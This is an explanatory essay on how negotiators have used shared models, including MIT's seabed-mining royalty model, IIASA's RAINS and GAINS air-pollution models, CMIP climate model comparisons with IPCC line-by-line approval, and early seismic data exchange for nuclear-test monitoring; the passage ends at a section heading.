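The ozone parties shared measurements of what had already happened. Negotiators who are writing a tax or a pollution limit also need to predict the effects of terms that nobody has tried. Governments that use rival models for these predictions can sign deals that harm both sides. In at least two negotiations, on payments for deep-seabed mining and on acid rain in Europe, governments with opposed interests tested their proposals on a shared computer model.

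### A price for mines that nobody had built

Polymetallic nodules, which are lumps of manganese and iron oxide, lie on parts of the deep ocean floor. In one region of the Pacific they are rich in nickel, copper and cobalt. In 1970 the United Nations declared such resources the "common heritage of mankind". More than 150 countries took part in the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, which began its main work in 1974 and had to decide what that phrase meant in practice. The Group of 77, a bloc of over 100 developing countries, would not accept the rest of the treaty without a deal on the seabed.

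Tommy Koh, Singapore's ambassador, chaired the group that negotiated what mining companies would pay to a new International Seabed Authority. No seabed mine existed yet to show how profitable mining would be. Developing countries expected large profits and wanted high payments, while industrial countries expected modest profits and wanted low payments.

A model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) let them do calculations. Lance Antrim, who helped build it and later joined the US delegation, describes its history in a volume edited by his MIT colleague J. D. Nyhart, *Coastal Zone and Continental Shelf Conflict Resolution* (1985). The model grew out of a course in law and engineering and a graduate thesis on how regulation affects mining companies' investments. The first version was on paper, and one calculation took more than a day. NOAA then paid MIT to put it on a computer.

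Industry and the US government had published only general cost estimates, so the MIT team worked out the cost of a mine piece by piece: exploration, mining, shipping and metal processing. Where the equipment did not exist, they scaled up known costs from offshore oil, shipping and ore processing. For each year of the mine's life, the model took revenue from metal sales and subtracted investment, running costs, taxes and payments to the Authority. It then calculated the internal rate of return, the interest rate *r* at which all the yearly cash flows *C*, discounted to the present, add up to zero:

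Σ *C*ₜ / (1 + *r*)ᵗ = 0

A company invests only if *r* is higher than what it could earn elsewhere. A delegate could enter a proposed royalty into the model and see how much it reduced *r* and how much the Authority would receive.

### Why developing countries trusted an American model

Developing countries had obvious reasons to be suspicious of the model. The US government had paid for it, American companies wanted to mine, and some of the MIT team now worked for the US delegation.

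It helped that delegates could examine how the model worked. In 1977 the team sent government agencies and outside experts a draft showing the model's structure and all its variables, and industry specialists criticised it in detail at a workshop. The team revised the model and published it in March 1978 with its assumptions explained. A delegate who thought the model's nickel price was too low could ask for a run with a higher one.

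In late 1978 MIT and NOAA made the model available to the whole conference, on the recommendation of Elliot Richardson, who led the US delegation. The Neptune Group, a set of church organisations that supported the talks, hosted a workshop where the MIT team explained the model to delegates from both camps and to mining companies. The workshop took place on a Saturday, away from UN grounds, so that nobody would mistake it for official approval.

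Representatives of the European mining industry criticised the model. Antrim thinks this was partly because it gave delegates a source of information independent of the companies. The criticism persuaded developing countries that the model wasn't biased against them. Then Jens Evensen, a Norwegian ambassador whom they respected, asked how his own proposal performed. The team had already tested it, and when Evensen heard the results, he said he would use them to revise the proposal. Delegates from both camps were in the room, so the results became common knowledge among them.

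The results were uncomfortable for both sides. A former American negotiator quoted by Antrim said the study had shown that some of the rich countries' economic fears were overblown and that some of the developing countries' rhetoric would not produce a healthy industry. As an American, the negotiator may have been biased, and Antrim was not neutral either. Better evidence is that neither side later tried to reopen the payment terms, even when the treaty as a whole came under attack.

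The team ran a compact version of the model at the conference on an Apple II, and Koh's experts used it to test scores of possible compromises. Americans ran the machine, but by agreement with the US delegation, only Koh's group received the results.

The model did not persuade everyone. Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee responsible for the seabed, complained in 1978 that delegates were "adopting models and systems of calculations on fictitious data" and had become spectators at a contest between experts. His complaint about the data had some merit, because every cost was an estimate for a mine that did not exist.

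### A deal that did not need an agreed forecast

Koh's compromise of August 1979 combined an application fee of $500,000, a minimum payment of $1 million a year, a royalty on metal sales and a share of the profits from mining. Until a company had recovered 110 percent of its investment, the royalty was 2 percent and the Authority's share of profits rose from 35 to 50 percent as the mine became more profitable. After that, the royalty was 4 percent and the share rose from 40 to 70 percent. MIT tested the package on six imaginary mines, three of which appear here:

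| Mine | Return before payments | Return after payments | Total paid to the Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 7.0% | 6.1% | $258 million |
| Middling | 15.4% | 13.8% | $574 million |
| Strongest | 26.6% | 23.9% | $1,964 million |

The two periods used a difference in the camps' priorities. Developing countries wanted a large total and didn't much mind when it arrived, while companies wanted to keep their income in the early years. A company that requires a 10 percent return values a dollar due in ten years at about 39 cents today, so postponing a payment saves the company a lot and costs the Authority's supporters little in their own view.

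Under the sliding scale, the Authority would collect nearly $2 billion if the developing countries were right about profits, and far less if the companies were right. The two sides therefore never had to agree on how profitable mining would be, only on the arithmetic that connects costs and prices to payments. That required far fewer shared facts than agreeing on a forecast would have.

In 1979 the US delegation had used 14 MIT scenarios to argue that an earlier draft put too heavy a burden on poor mines. Koh's compromise took much more money from the strong mine than from the weak one, but it still took a slightly larger share of the weak mine's return, 13 percent compared with 10 percent for the strong mine.

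James Sebenius, a US Commerce Department economist who had seen that the model could help the talks, later studied four negotiations that used models. In *The computer as mediator* (1982), he argued that a model that appears independent and credible can do some of a mediator's work. It can suggest gains for both sides, and it lets opponents leave entrenched positions without seeming to concede. He thought it was less useful where negotiators' basic values clash.

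The seabed negotiations reached that limit because no calculation of returns could settle who had the right to mine. The first part of Sebenius's book about them, *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (1984), is titled "Agreement in the small, disagreement in the large". The United States reviewed the whole treaty, drew up a long list of changes it wanted, none of them to the payment terms, and then refused to sign. Its objections included who would control mining and whether companies would have to share technology. A 1994 agreement, meant to bring industrial countries in, dropped the detailed payment rates before anyone had mined under them. According to Neville and Green's *The false promise of deep-sea mining*, the United States announced in March 2025 that it would pursue mining in international waters with The Metals Company, outside the Authority's process.

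The Authority has since gone back to MIT for help with new payment rules. For a comparison of four nodule-mining models published by the International Seabed Authority (2022), MIT had to assess a German government model from a report and officials' answers to questions, without seeing the model itself. Southern Fried Science's *Updated financial model for deep sea mining makes more sense fewer dollars* explains that the 2018 version of MIT's own model greatly overvalued manganese because it assumed that all of it would go to one specialised market, much smaller than the market for manganese ore. An updated version followed. Outsiders could find the mistake because they could read the assumption.

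### From chimneys to forests

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which winds can carry hundreds of kilometres before it falls as acid on forests and lakes, often in another country. In a 1985 protocol, 21 countries agreed to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by at least 30 percent by 1993. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* points out that they did so without an integrated model. Every party met the target, but critics noted that a uniform percentage had little to do with where the damage occurred.

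For the next protocol, negotiators turned to the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna. Twelve countries, led by the United States and the Soviet Union, had founded it in 1972 to ease Cold War tensions. Its first director, Howard Raiffa, wrote in *Contributions of Applied Systems Analysis to International Negotiation* that it was important that no country could use the institute's analysis to gain an advantage over another. IIASA preferred to model the science of problems such as acid rain and keep its distance from the bargaining. Neither bloc owned the model, so it avoided much of the suspicion that MIT's team had to overcome.

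The model, called RAINS, worked in four steps:

1. It estimated each country's emissions from the fuel it expected to burn and the filters or cleaner fuels it expected to use. By the late 1990s, UNECE (1998), the UN commission that hosts the treaty, described inputs for 22 fuel types in six economic sectors, taken from national energy projections.
2. It applied a source-receptor matrix, a table giving the share of each country's emissions that lands in each place. Scientists derive it from weather, measurements and a detailed model of the atmosphere.
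3. It compared the result with each place's critical load. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines this as the highest yearly deposition at which long-term harm to an ecosystem is unlikely. Thin soil over granite can bear much less acid than soil rich in lime.
4. It searched for the cheapest set of national cuts that would bring deposition down to a chosen target.

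The second step is a sum. If *E*ᵢ is what country *i* emits, *t*ᵢⱼ is the share of it that lands in place *j*, and *b*ⱼ is the deposition from other sources, then total deposition in *j* is

*D*ⱼ = *b*ⱼ + Σ *t*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢ

Suppose that countries A and B each emit 100 units of sulphur, and that a forest receives 20 percent of A's emissions, 50 percent of B's and none from elsewhere. Total deposition is 0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 70 units. If the forest's critical load is 50, deposition must fall by 20. B could achieve this alone by cutting 40 units, but A acting alone would have to cut all 100. If both cut by the same percentage, each would cut about 29 units, or 57 in total.

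The cheapest plan also depends on each country's costs. Suppose that each unit cut costs B €500, while A can cut its first 30 units for €150 each and then pays €600. One unit of relief for the forest takes five units cut in A or two in B, so it costs €750 through A's cheap cuts, €1,000 through B's cuts and €3,000 through A's expensive ones. A should therefore cut 30 units and B 28, for €18,500 in total, compared with €20,000 if B made all the cuts. RAINS did this kind of calculation for dozens of countries and many places at once.

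The formula assumes that doubling a country's emissions doubles what it deposits. This is a fair approximation for sulphur, and it made the calculation simple enough to run many times. In June 1992 IIASA presented 11 scenarios to the task force preparing the new protocol (IIASA, 1992). IIASA's *The RAINS Model* describes RAINS as the first computer model at the centre of a major environmental negotiation.

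The protocol that governments signed in Oslo in 1994 only partly followed the model's least-cost answer. Protecting every ecosystem would have been extremely expensive, and in some places impossible, so negotiators worked from a scenario that closed 60 percent of the gap between current deposition and the critical load. In the example, the gap is 20 units, so deposition would fall by 12 units, to 58, and B alone would need to cut only 24 units. Governments used the model to see what a target would require, then bargained over how much of it to accept and by when. Britain, whose emissions reached much of northern Europe, had until 2010 to complete its 80 percent cut, although the scenario was for 2000.

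### How governments check GAINS today

IIASA developed RAINS into a broader model, GAINS, in 2006. Governments are using it to revise the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, which covers several air pollutants. They are considering targets to halve the harm to health and ecosystems between 2015 and 2040. Kiesewetter, Klimont and colleagues (2025) explain in *Implications of scenarios for the Gothenburg Protocol Revision on urban air quality* that GAINS still relies on a linear approximation of the full atmospheric model. Ozone responds less regularly to emission cuts, so IIASA adds a curved relationship where the linear approximation fails.

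National experts have always been able to compare IIASA's figures with their own, and in the 1990s some countries calculated their own cost curves to do so. Recently the checking has become more formal. In December 2025, governments paused preparations for talks on national commitments so that experts could go through the emissions baseline with IIASA, according to *Revision of the Gothenburg Protocol*, a presentation by the chair of the negotiating group (Spranger, 2026). IIASA held 27 consultation meetings with EU member states between late February and May 2026, according to slides from the treaty's task force on emission inventories (TFEIP, 2026).

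The *Chairs report* (2026) from TFIAM, the treaty's task force on modelling, describes how some governments' figures compared with those from GAINS. French experts thought the two matched rather well. Dutch experts expected lower ammonia emissions than GAINS projected because they assumed that farmers would keep fewer animals. Germany projected higher nitrogen oxide emissions than GAINS, which assumed less driving and faster decarbonisation of industry. Germany's figures for fine particles also left out some particles that form as hot exhaust gases cool.

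These comparisons turn a vague complaint about a foreign model into a disagreement over cattle numbers or kilometres driven, which experts can investigate. They don't show who is right, and a government has a reason to argue for figures that would lighten its own obligations. IIASA cannot change some of the figures, because the GAINS baseline for EU countries takes its energy and farming projections from two other models, PRIMES and CAPRI. TFIAM has asked the European Commission to put national experts in touch with the teams that run those models.

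Governments also choose some of the assumptions. One dispute is over whether the target for deaths from air pollution should account for a growing and ageing population. Suppose pollution kills 1,000 people in 2015 and the goal is 500 deaths by 2040. If the population stays the same, risk per person must fall by half. If a larger elderly population would raise deaths to 1,250 at the same pollution level, risk per person must fall by 60 percent. The treaty's executive body asked IIASA to assume an unchanging population when setting targets. AirClim (2025), an environmental group, warned that this could make the targets less ambitious, particularly for the EU. TFIAM accepted the assumption for targets but not for comparing costs with benefits, because the costs in GAINS already reflect a changing population.

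Fairness proved harder to put into the model. IIASA tested ways to narrow the gap in extra costs between western Europe and the poorer countries to the east, including Türkiye, so that those poorer countries could ratify more easily. None gained much support, and governments asked for the cheapest solution for the region as a whole. Spranger's slides list limits on each country's costs among the options that might be more acceptable but less efficient, and leave governments to choose the model run that fits their ambitions. According to AirClim's *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision*, agreement is not expected before the end of 2027.

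### Why these questions suited a model

If the Aegean delegations were arguing about air pollution, they would already have a common tool, since GAINS covers both countries. Türkiye, which has not joined the Gothenburg Protocol, compares its emission figures with those in GAINS and plans to improve its own step by step. A model can calculate how much pollution lands on a forest or how a royalty affects a mine's return because people agree on what a right answer would look like, even when they dispute the inputs. They have no such agreement about which country has the better claim to an islet, so no model can calculate that.

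Sharing a language model would not produce the same kind of agreement, even about pollution. In the MIT model, delegates who doubted the nickel price could change it and see the effect, and Dutch officials could trace a gap in GAINS to livestock. A language model may have billions of parameters, none of which represents a price or a number of cattle, so two governments that accepted the same chatbot could not find the assumption they disagreed about. They would do better to have it help their experts write a small model in which both sides can read every equation.

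## National climate models and the IPCC

European governments share one model when they argue over air pollution, but there are dozens of global climate models, because research centres in the United States, China, Russia, Japan, Britain and elsewhere have each built their own, mostly with public money. Like national AI systems, these models produce different answers to the same questions, yet almost every government has agreed to a single account of what is happening to the climate. One institution compares the models, and another uses research, including that comparison, to write sentences that governments approve.

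### The same experiments for every model

A climate model divides the atmosphere and the oceans into boxes and calculates how heat, air and water move between them. The boxes in the atmosphere are often about 100 kilometres wide, far larger than a cloud. Each team therefore has to write approximate rules for how clouds behave, and models with different rules simulate different climates.

In 1995 the World Climate Research Programme set up the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) to measure these differences. Carbon Brief's *Guest post* on CMIP's newest round explains that the centres run common experiments with the same inputs, so that scientists can see where the results agree. Economists at Brookings and ozone modellers at Würzburg made similar comparisons in the 1980s, but CMIP has continued for three decades. Every participating centre runs a small core of experiments, including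 one in which carbon dioxide stays at its pre-industrial level, one in which it follows the record since 1850, and one in which it quadruples at once. The centres then put their output in a common format on a shared network of servers, where anyone can download it. They may keep their program code private, because other centres need only the output.

### One number, many answers

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles and stays doubled. Running a full model for the thousands of years that the oceans take to settle would require too much computing, so scientists estimate the end point from the experiment with quadrupled carbon dioxide. Suppose the planet at first absorbs 8 watts per square metre more than it gives off, and this imbalance shrinks to 3 watts once the model has warmed by 4°C. Each degree has removed 1.25 watts, so at that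 rate the imbalance will disappear at 8 / 1.25 = 6.4°C. Quadrupling is two doublings, so the sensitivity is half of that, 3.2°C.

Clouds can change this result a lot. If low clouds thin out as the planet warms, they reflect less sunlight, and each degree of warming removes less of the imbalance. If each degree removes 0.8 watts instead of 1.25, the sensitivity in this example rises to 5°C.

CMIP6, the latest completed round, produced the widest spread of sensitivities since the 1990s. Gerald Meehl of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) and colleagues reported in 2020 that it ran from 1.8 to 5.6°C. These are some of the models:

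| Model | Built in | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| INM-CM4-8 | Russia | 1.8°C |
| CAMS-CSM1-0 | China | 2.3°C |
| MIROC6 | Japan | 2.6°C |
| GISS-E2-1-G | United States | 2.7°C |
| MPI-ESM1-2 | Germany | 3.0°C |
| NESM3 | China | 4.7°C |
| E3SM | United States | 5.3°C |
| CanESM5 | Canada | 5.6°C |

The difference is large enough to matter in a negotiation. Suppose carbon dioxide stayed at about 430 parts per million, roughly today's level. That is 0.62 of a doubling from the preindustrial level of 280. A government that trusted only the Russian model would expect this carbon dioxide to cause about 1.1°C of eventual warming, while one that trusted only the Canadian model would expect 3.5°C. Like the finance ministries in Frankel's calculations, they might sign a deal that made sense to each of them for incompatible reasons.

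The country that built a model is a poor guide to its sensitivity. Russia and Canada both export oil, which might give them a reason to play down warming, but Russia's model is at the low end of the table and Canada's is at the high end. The two American models differ by 2.6°C and the two Chinese models by 2.4°C, each about two thirds of the gap between the lowest and highest models in the table.

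Models from different countries are also not fully independent, because teams borrow code. China's NESM3 uses an atmosphere from Germany, and Norway's model shares most of its atmosphere with CESM2, NCAR's own model. Several models can therefore agree because they inherited the same mistake. Models that share code can also disagree. CESM2 has a sensitivity of 5.2°C and Norway's model 2.5°C, largely because their oceans take up heat differently.

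### The hot models

The average climate sensitivity of the CMIP6 models is about 3.7°C. It had become normal to treat such an average as the best estimate and the spread as the uncertainty. Scientists call this practice "model democracy", in which every model counts the same, according to BloombergQuint's *Why Are Some Climate Models Running Red Hot?* It works tolerably if the models' errors scatter evenly around the truth, but in CMIP6 they did not. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather told Climate Foresight, in *The “hot model” problem*, that about 20 percent of the models had a sensitivity of 5°C or more.

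Scientists could check such results against past climates. Evidence such as the chemistry of seafloor shells indicates that during the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the Earth was roughly 5 to 7°C colder than in preindustrial times. When researchers ran CESM2 with ice-age conditions, it cooled by more than 11°C. They traced part of the problem to the model's limit on ice particles in clouds, and removing that limit lowered its climate sensitivity to about 4°C.

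In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, therefore relied mainly on studies of individual processes such as cloud changes, on warming since the nineteenth century, and on past climates, rather than using the models' own sensitivities as direct evidence. It also used relationships between models' sensitivities and things that people can observe.

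Since the late nineteenth century, human activity has added about 2.2 watts per square metre to the planet's energy supply. The planet has warmed by about 1°C and still absorbs 0.6 watts more than it gives off, so that warming has offset 1.6 watts. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts, which suggests roughly 4 / 1.6 = 2.5°C of warming. The estimate is sensitive to air pollution, which cools the planet by an uncertain amount. If the net addition were only 1.6 watts, the estimate would be 4°C. The pattern of ocean warming so far has probably also held temperatures down, so 2.5°C is likely to be too low.

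During the ice age, lower greenhouse gas concentrations, bright ice sheets and dust reduced Earth's energy supply by about 8 watts per square metre. If the planet cooled by 6°C, each watt changed the temperature by 0.75°C, and 4 watts would change it by 3°C. The uncertainty in this estimate comes mostly from the temperature and the effect of the ice and dust, not from modern air pollution.

Combining estimates with different weaknesses narrows the range. If a sensitivity of 5°C is one third as plausible as 3°C under each of three independent lines of evidence, it is only 1/27 as plausible under all three. The real lines are not fully independent, so the IPCC gained less than this, but it still gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a best estimate of 3°C. Its 2013 report had given 1.5 to 4.5°C, the same range that a committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney proposed in 1979, when there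 were only two modelling groups to consult. Checking the models against other evidence halved a range that three decades of better models had not narrowed.

The IPCC applied the same logic to its forecasts of global temperature, which *Too Hot To Be True* (Lange, 2022) lists as new in the report. Other researchers were slower to do so. *Climate simulations* (Hausfather et al., 2022) urged them to stop averaging every model, and suggested either leaving out models that warm unrealistically fast or studying the effects of a given amount of warming whenever each model reaches it. This matters in Lange's own field, where two of the five climate models behind a widely used set of impact studies were among those that warm too fast.

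The models that lost influence came mostly from Canada, Britain and the United States, and some of the researchers who reduced their influence worked at the centres that had built them. No government had a national position on cloud ice, so none had to give one up. National language models are different. When a Chinese model leaves out Tiananmen, it follows its government's position, so its developer has no incentive to find the error and a strong incentive to keep it.

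CMIP's method would still work for some of the questions that officials put to AI systems. Developers could agree on a set of factual questions, put them to their systems in the same way and publish all the answers, and experts could weigh those answers against outside evidence. This would work better for the Aegean nitrogen figure, which water samples can check, than for the question of which country has the stronger claim to an islet.

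### How the IPCC turns research into text

The WMO and UNEP, which also sponsor the ozone assessments, created the IPCC in 1988. It does no research of its own. Its three working groups cover climate science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (ways to cut emissions), and each produces a major report roughly every six to eight years.

Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists elected by governments selects volunteer authors, considering region and gender as well as expertise. The 2021 science report had 234 authors from 66 countries and cited more than 14,000 papers.

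Experts comment on a first draft, and experts and governments comment on a second. Governments then comment on the final draft of the summary. The 2021 authors had to respond to about 78,000 comments, and review editors checked that they did. Researchers can register to take part in the first stage. According to *Engage with the IPCC*, from the American university network USAA-IPCC, they could register to review the draft on impacts in autumn 2026 and can still register to review the one on mitigation.

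The authors use standard terms to show how sure they are of their findings. They state a level of confidence, from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence there is and how far it agrees. When they can estimate a probability, they use fixed terms: "virtually certain" means at least 99 percent, "very likely" at least 90, "likely" at least 66, and "about as likely as not" between 33 and 66. For climate sensitivity, in 2021 they had high confidence in the likely range of 2.5 to 4°C but only medium confidence in the upper end of the very likely range, 5°C. A government can therefore see that the experts find sensitivities near 5°C hard to rule out, without reading the dispute about clouds.

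The fixed vocabulary also lets governments follow a finding over time. In 2001, the IPCC called human activity "likely" the main cause of recent warming. It raised this to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. The 2021 report called human influence unequivocal.

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave IPCC sentences to people in 24 countries and 17 languages. They reported in 2014 that readers took "very likely" to mean a probability much lower than 90 percent, and "very unlikely" to mean a much higher probability than intended. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced the error. Negotiators who read the same sentence in different translations may therefore understand it differently.

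The last step is line-by-line approval of the summary, which the UN's new scientific panel on AI leaves out. Government delegates and authors meet, put each sentence on a screen, and discuss it until nobody objects. Governments accept the full report without going through it line by line. In 2021, about 300 participants met online for 11 days to approve a summary and finished less than an hour late (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2021). *IPCC report warns of increased losses and damages with more global warming* (Bose and Bomzan, 2022) describes two weeks of "intense wrangling" over the 2022 summary on impacts.

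Approval is the kind of public act that the two-country pollution game needed. Each delegation watches the others accept each sentence, so the summary is as close to common knowledge as governments get. The rules also protect the science by requiring the summary to be consistent with the underlying chapters. Delegates therefore cannot add a claim that the chapters don't support, though they can keep objecting to a supported claim until it is removed.

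### What governments cut in 2014

When governments approved the IPCC's summary on mitigation in Berlin in April 2014, they removed charts that grouped countries by income and tracked each group's emissions, along with much of the accompanying text. The charts showed the fastest growth among upper-middle-income countries, a group that included China. The 1992 climate convention gives most obligations to a fixed list of countries that were industrialised at the time, and several developing countries feared that the charts would be used to argue for a new list.

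The section on international cooperation lost even more. Robert Stavins, the Harvard economist who had led the underlying chapter, complained in an open letter that delegates had deleted almost three quarters of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples, because they removed any sentence that made even one government uncomfortable. He saw a conflict of interest because many of the people approving the summary of research on climate negotiations were themselves negotiators. The charts and the chapter remained available in the full report, but without the governments' approval.

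The deleted charts combined findings about emissions with a choice about how to group countries. David Victor, an IPCC author, and two colleagues argued in *Science* that analysts need to group countries to say anything useful about emissions. Navroz Dubash, another IPCC author, and colleagues replied in the same journal that grouping them by current income was itself a choice with political consequences. Nobody in Berlin seriously disputed the emissions figures for each country. But the choice of groups implied something about responsibility, since a chart of emissions per person since 1850 would have made the same countries look very different. The nitrogen figure in the Aegean also depends on somebody's choice of years and stations, but in Berlin the choice was also the subject of the negotiation.

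### Does approval make findings cautious?

Stavins's letter describes a broader criticism, that a text every government must approve will include only what the most reluctant government will accept. The IPCC has underestimated some changes. Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues found in 2012 that sea level had been rising about 60 percent faster than the IPCC's central projections. But governments aren't necessarily the cause. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they fear accusations of alarmism more than they fear missing something. The sea-level projections already left out rapid changes in the ice sheets, which scientists could not yet calculate, before any government delegate saw the draft.

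Katharine Mach and colleagues examined the drafts in 2016 and found that summaries usually grew by 17 to 53 percent during government review and approval, as delegates asked for explanations and qualifications. The exceptions they identified were politically sensitive passages on which governments could not agree, which shrank. This supports a narrower criticism of approval than the usual one. Approval does little harm to the physical science and the most harm close to the questions of who should pay and who should act.

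Defenders reply that approval makes up for this because governments can't easily dismiss the remaining text once their own delegates have accepted it. The strongest evidence is from Dubai in 2023, when governments completed the first "global stocktake", the five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Their joint decision recognised that keeping warming to 1.5°C requires cutting emissions by 43 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2035, compared with 2019. Those figures came from the IPCC's summaries, and every government accepted them, including Saudi Arabia and Russia.

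However, this commitment does not oblige governments to support the findings in negotiations. In October 2018, governments approved the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate summit in Katowice, Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the summit "welcome" the report, and the final text welcomed only its timely completion. The four governments were preventing the findings from gaining weight in the negotiations, which they could do without disputing them or withdrawing their approval of any sentence.

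### The fight over dates

Because approved findings do carry some weight, governments also fight over when they appear. The second stocktake will end at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028. In October 2026, at a meeting in Addis Ababa, governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree when to publish the three main reports of the IPCC's seventh cycle. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, for the NGO collective Third World Network, lists the four options left at the end:

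| Option | Climate science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

All four put the report on climate science in the spring of 2028. The governments disagree about the reports that concern money and obligations, and the same division appeared in Berlin.

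Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, reports that many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports before COP33, while Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time. Russia calls Option 3 ideal. India says it is concerned about whether scientists from developing countries can take part properly, and Saudi Arabia says overlapping reviews would overwhelm governments with few staff. The least developed countries have the fewest staff of all yet want the reports sooner, which is hard to reconcile with those arguments. The early options, 1 and 4, would only partly deliver what their supporters want. The technical phase of the stocktake finishes in June 2028, when only the first report would be ready, so the other two could inform only the political talks at the end.

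Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting cites a warning by the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, that publishing by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. Governments met again online in early December and postponed the decision on the timetable until a March meeting in Singapore. By Skea's deadline, the mitigation report will be too late for the stocktake unless he finds spare time in the schedule.

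Governments did at least agree on a budget for 2027, without which the secretariat could not have spent the money it already had. The dispute over the timetable had held up the budget, because some governments rejected proposals that they thought favoured one set of dates. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December session reports that the budget is only partial and that Skea called it a "severe compromise". More than 30 African governments had warned beforehand that poor connections and electricity supplies would make an online meeting difficult, and a negotiator from Chad reported that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part. Their low participation lends some support to India's argument about participation. It also weakens the IPCC's legitimacy, as Cash and colleagues use the term, because a text approved by consensus means less to a country whose delegate could not get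 online.

Meanwhile, researchers update the main figures without waiting for governments. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), the fourth in a yearly series that closely follows the IPCC's methods, put human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025, rising at 0.27°C per decade. Anyone can use these figures, but no government has approved them, so a negotiator can dispute them without going back on an earlier agreement.

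### An empty American seat

The United States helped to create the IPCC and has provided about 30 percent of all voluntary contributions to it, some $67 million. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American withdrawal describes how the country has disengaged since 2025. In March that year the US government missed an IPCC plenary for the first time since 1988, and it missed the next one in October. NASA ended the contract for the staff who supported the working group on mitigation and abolished the post of its chief scientist, Kate Calvin, who co-chairs that group. The government nominated no authors for the new reports and paid nothing in 2025. On January 7, 2026, President Trump ordered withdrawal from the IPCC and 65 other bodies, including the UN climate convention. The IPCC has no withdrawal procedure, because any member of the UN or the WMO may take part, so in practice the order means that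 the US will stay away and contribute no money.

American scientists still take part in the IPCC. Universities with observer status can nominate experts directly, and charities have helped to pay for travel. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors at American institutions across the three reports. The reports will therefore lose little scientific credibility, but the US government, which has been the largest funder, will be absent when other governments accept each sentence.

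The United States has also begun to produce its own account of climate science. In July 2025 the Department of Energy published a review by five researchers whom the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had selected. They argued, among other things, that climate models exaggerate warming, and pointed to the wide spread in the models' climate sensitivities. The Environmental Protection Agency cited the review when it proposed to revoke its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. More than 85 scientists published a rebuttal. The spread is real and CMIP had made it public, but the IPCC had accounted for it four years earlier by giving the hot models less weight. A country that leaves the shared process can still cite the model results it produced while ignoring the IPCC's assessment of them.

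### The next round of models

CMIP7, the new round, is supposed to supply results for the next IPCC reports. *An evolving CMIP7 and Fast Track in support of future climate assessment* (Dunne et al., 2025) describes its design. Modelling centres had complained that they could not sustain the growing list of experiments, so the organisers chose a smaller set, the Assessment Fast Track, to run in time for the IPCC. *Fast Track v2 survey analysis* (CMIP International Project Office, 2024) reports that 27 of 28 centres planned to contribute on a timetable requiring data by the end of 2026. Twenty could run their models from carbon dioxide emissions, letting the models calculate how much the oceans and forests absorb. Such runs are closer to what negotiators need, because governments promise to cut emissions, not concentrations.

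Results have begun to arrive. *All things CMIP7* (2026), an event held in November 2026 by the European ocean-modelling project EERIE, covered findings from data that centres had already submitted or were about to submit. Researchers in Boulder, Taipei and Tokyo will analyse the available results at a joint workshop in January 2027. CLIVAR, the climate research programme behind the workshop, gives March 15, 2027, as the IPCC's deadline for papers. If the last centres deliver at the end of December, scientists will have about ten weeks to analyse and write up their results. Any new hot models would be harder to identify in that time, although the 2021 authors left a method for dealing with them.

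## Who holds the data: nuclear-test monitoring and the origin of COVID-19

Anyone can download the output of the main climate models, whichever government paid for them. Governments are less open about nuclear tests and about outbreaks that might embarrass them. Experts who monitor nuclear tests get readings straight from a worldwide network of stations, but those who investigated the origin of COVID-19 had to ask governments, mainly China's, for nearly everything.

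### Trading seismic records in the Cold War

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on how many inspections were needed to check suspicious tremors. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with seismologists from both blocs and from neutral countries, to design a worldwide exchange of seismic data whether or not governments ever agreed to a full ban. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes how the group tested its designs in large trials.

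In the first trial, in 1984, countries mostly exchanged "Level I" data, a few numbers that analysts had read off each record, such as when a wave arrived and how strong it was. A government receiving them had to trust the foreign analyst who had read them. "Level II" data are the recorded waveforms, which anyone can reanalyse. In 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging these too, and a year later the group agreed to a second trial that included them. By then the project reached well beyond the two superpowers. The Conference on Disarmament lists 32 countries whose experts had presented national work to the group, including China, India, Pakistan and Iran.

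The main phase of the second trial ran for six weeks in 1991, with experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. For the third trial, the group replaced them with a single centre near Washington. NORSAR (1996), a Norwegian seismic institute, dates the trial's full operation to January 1, 1995, while governments in Geneva were negotiating the test ban. Seismologists had spent almost two decades on the system before the negotiators needed it, and a working prototype existed when the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996.

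### The same data for every member

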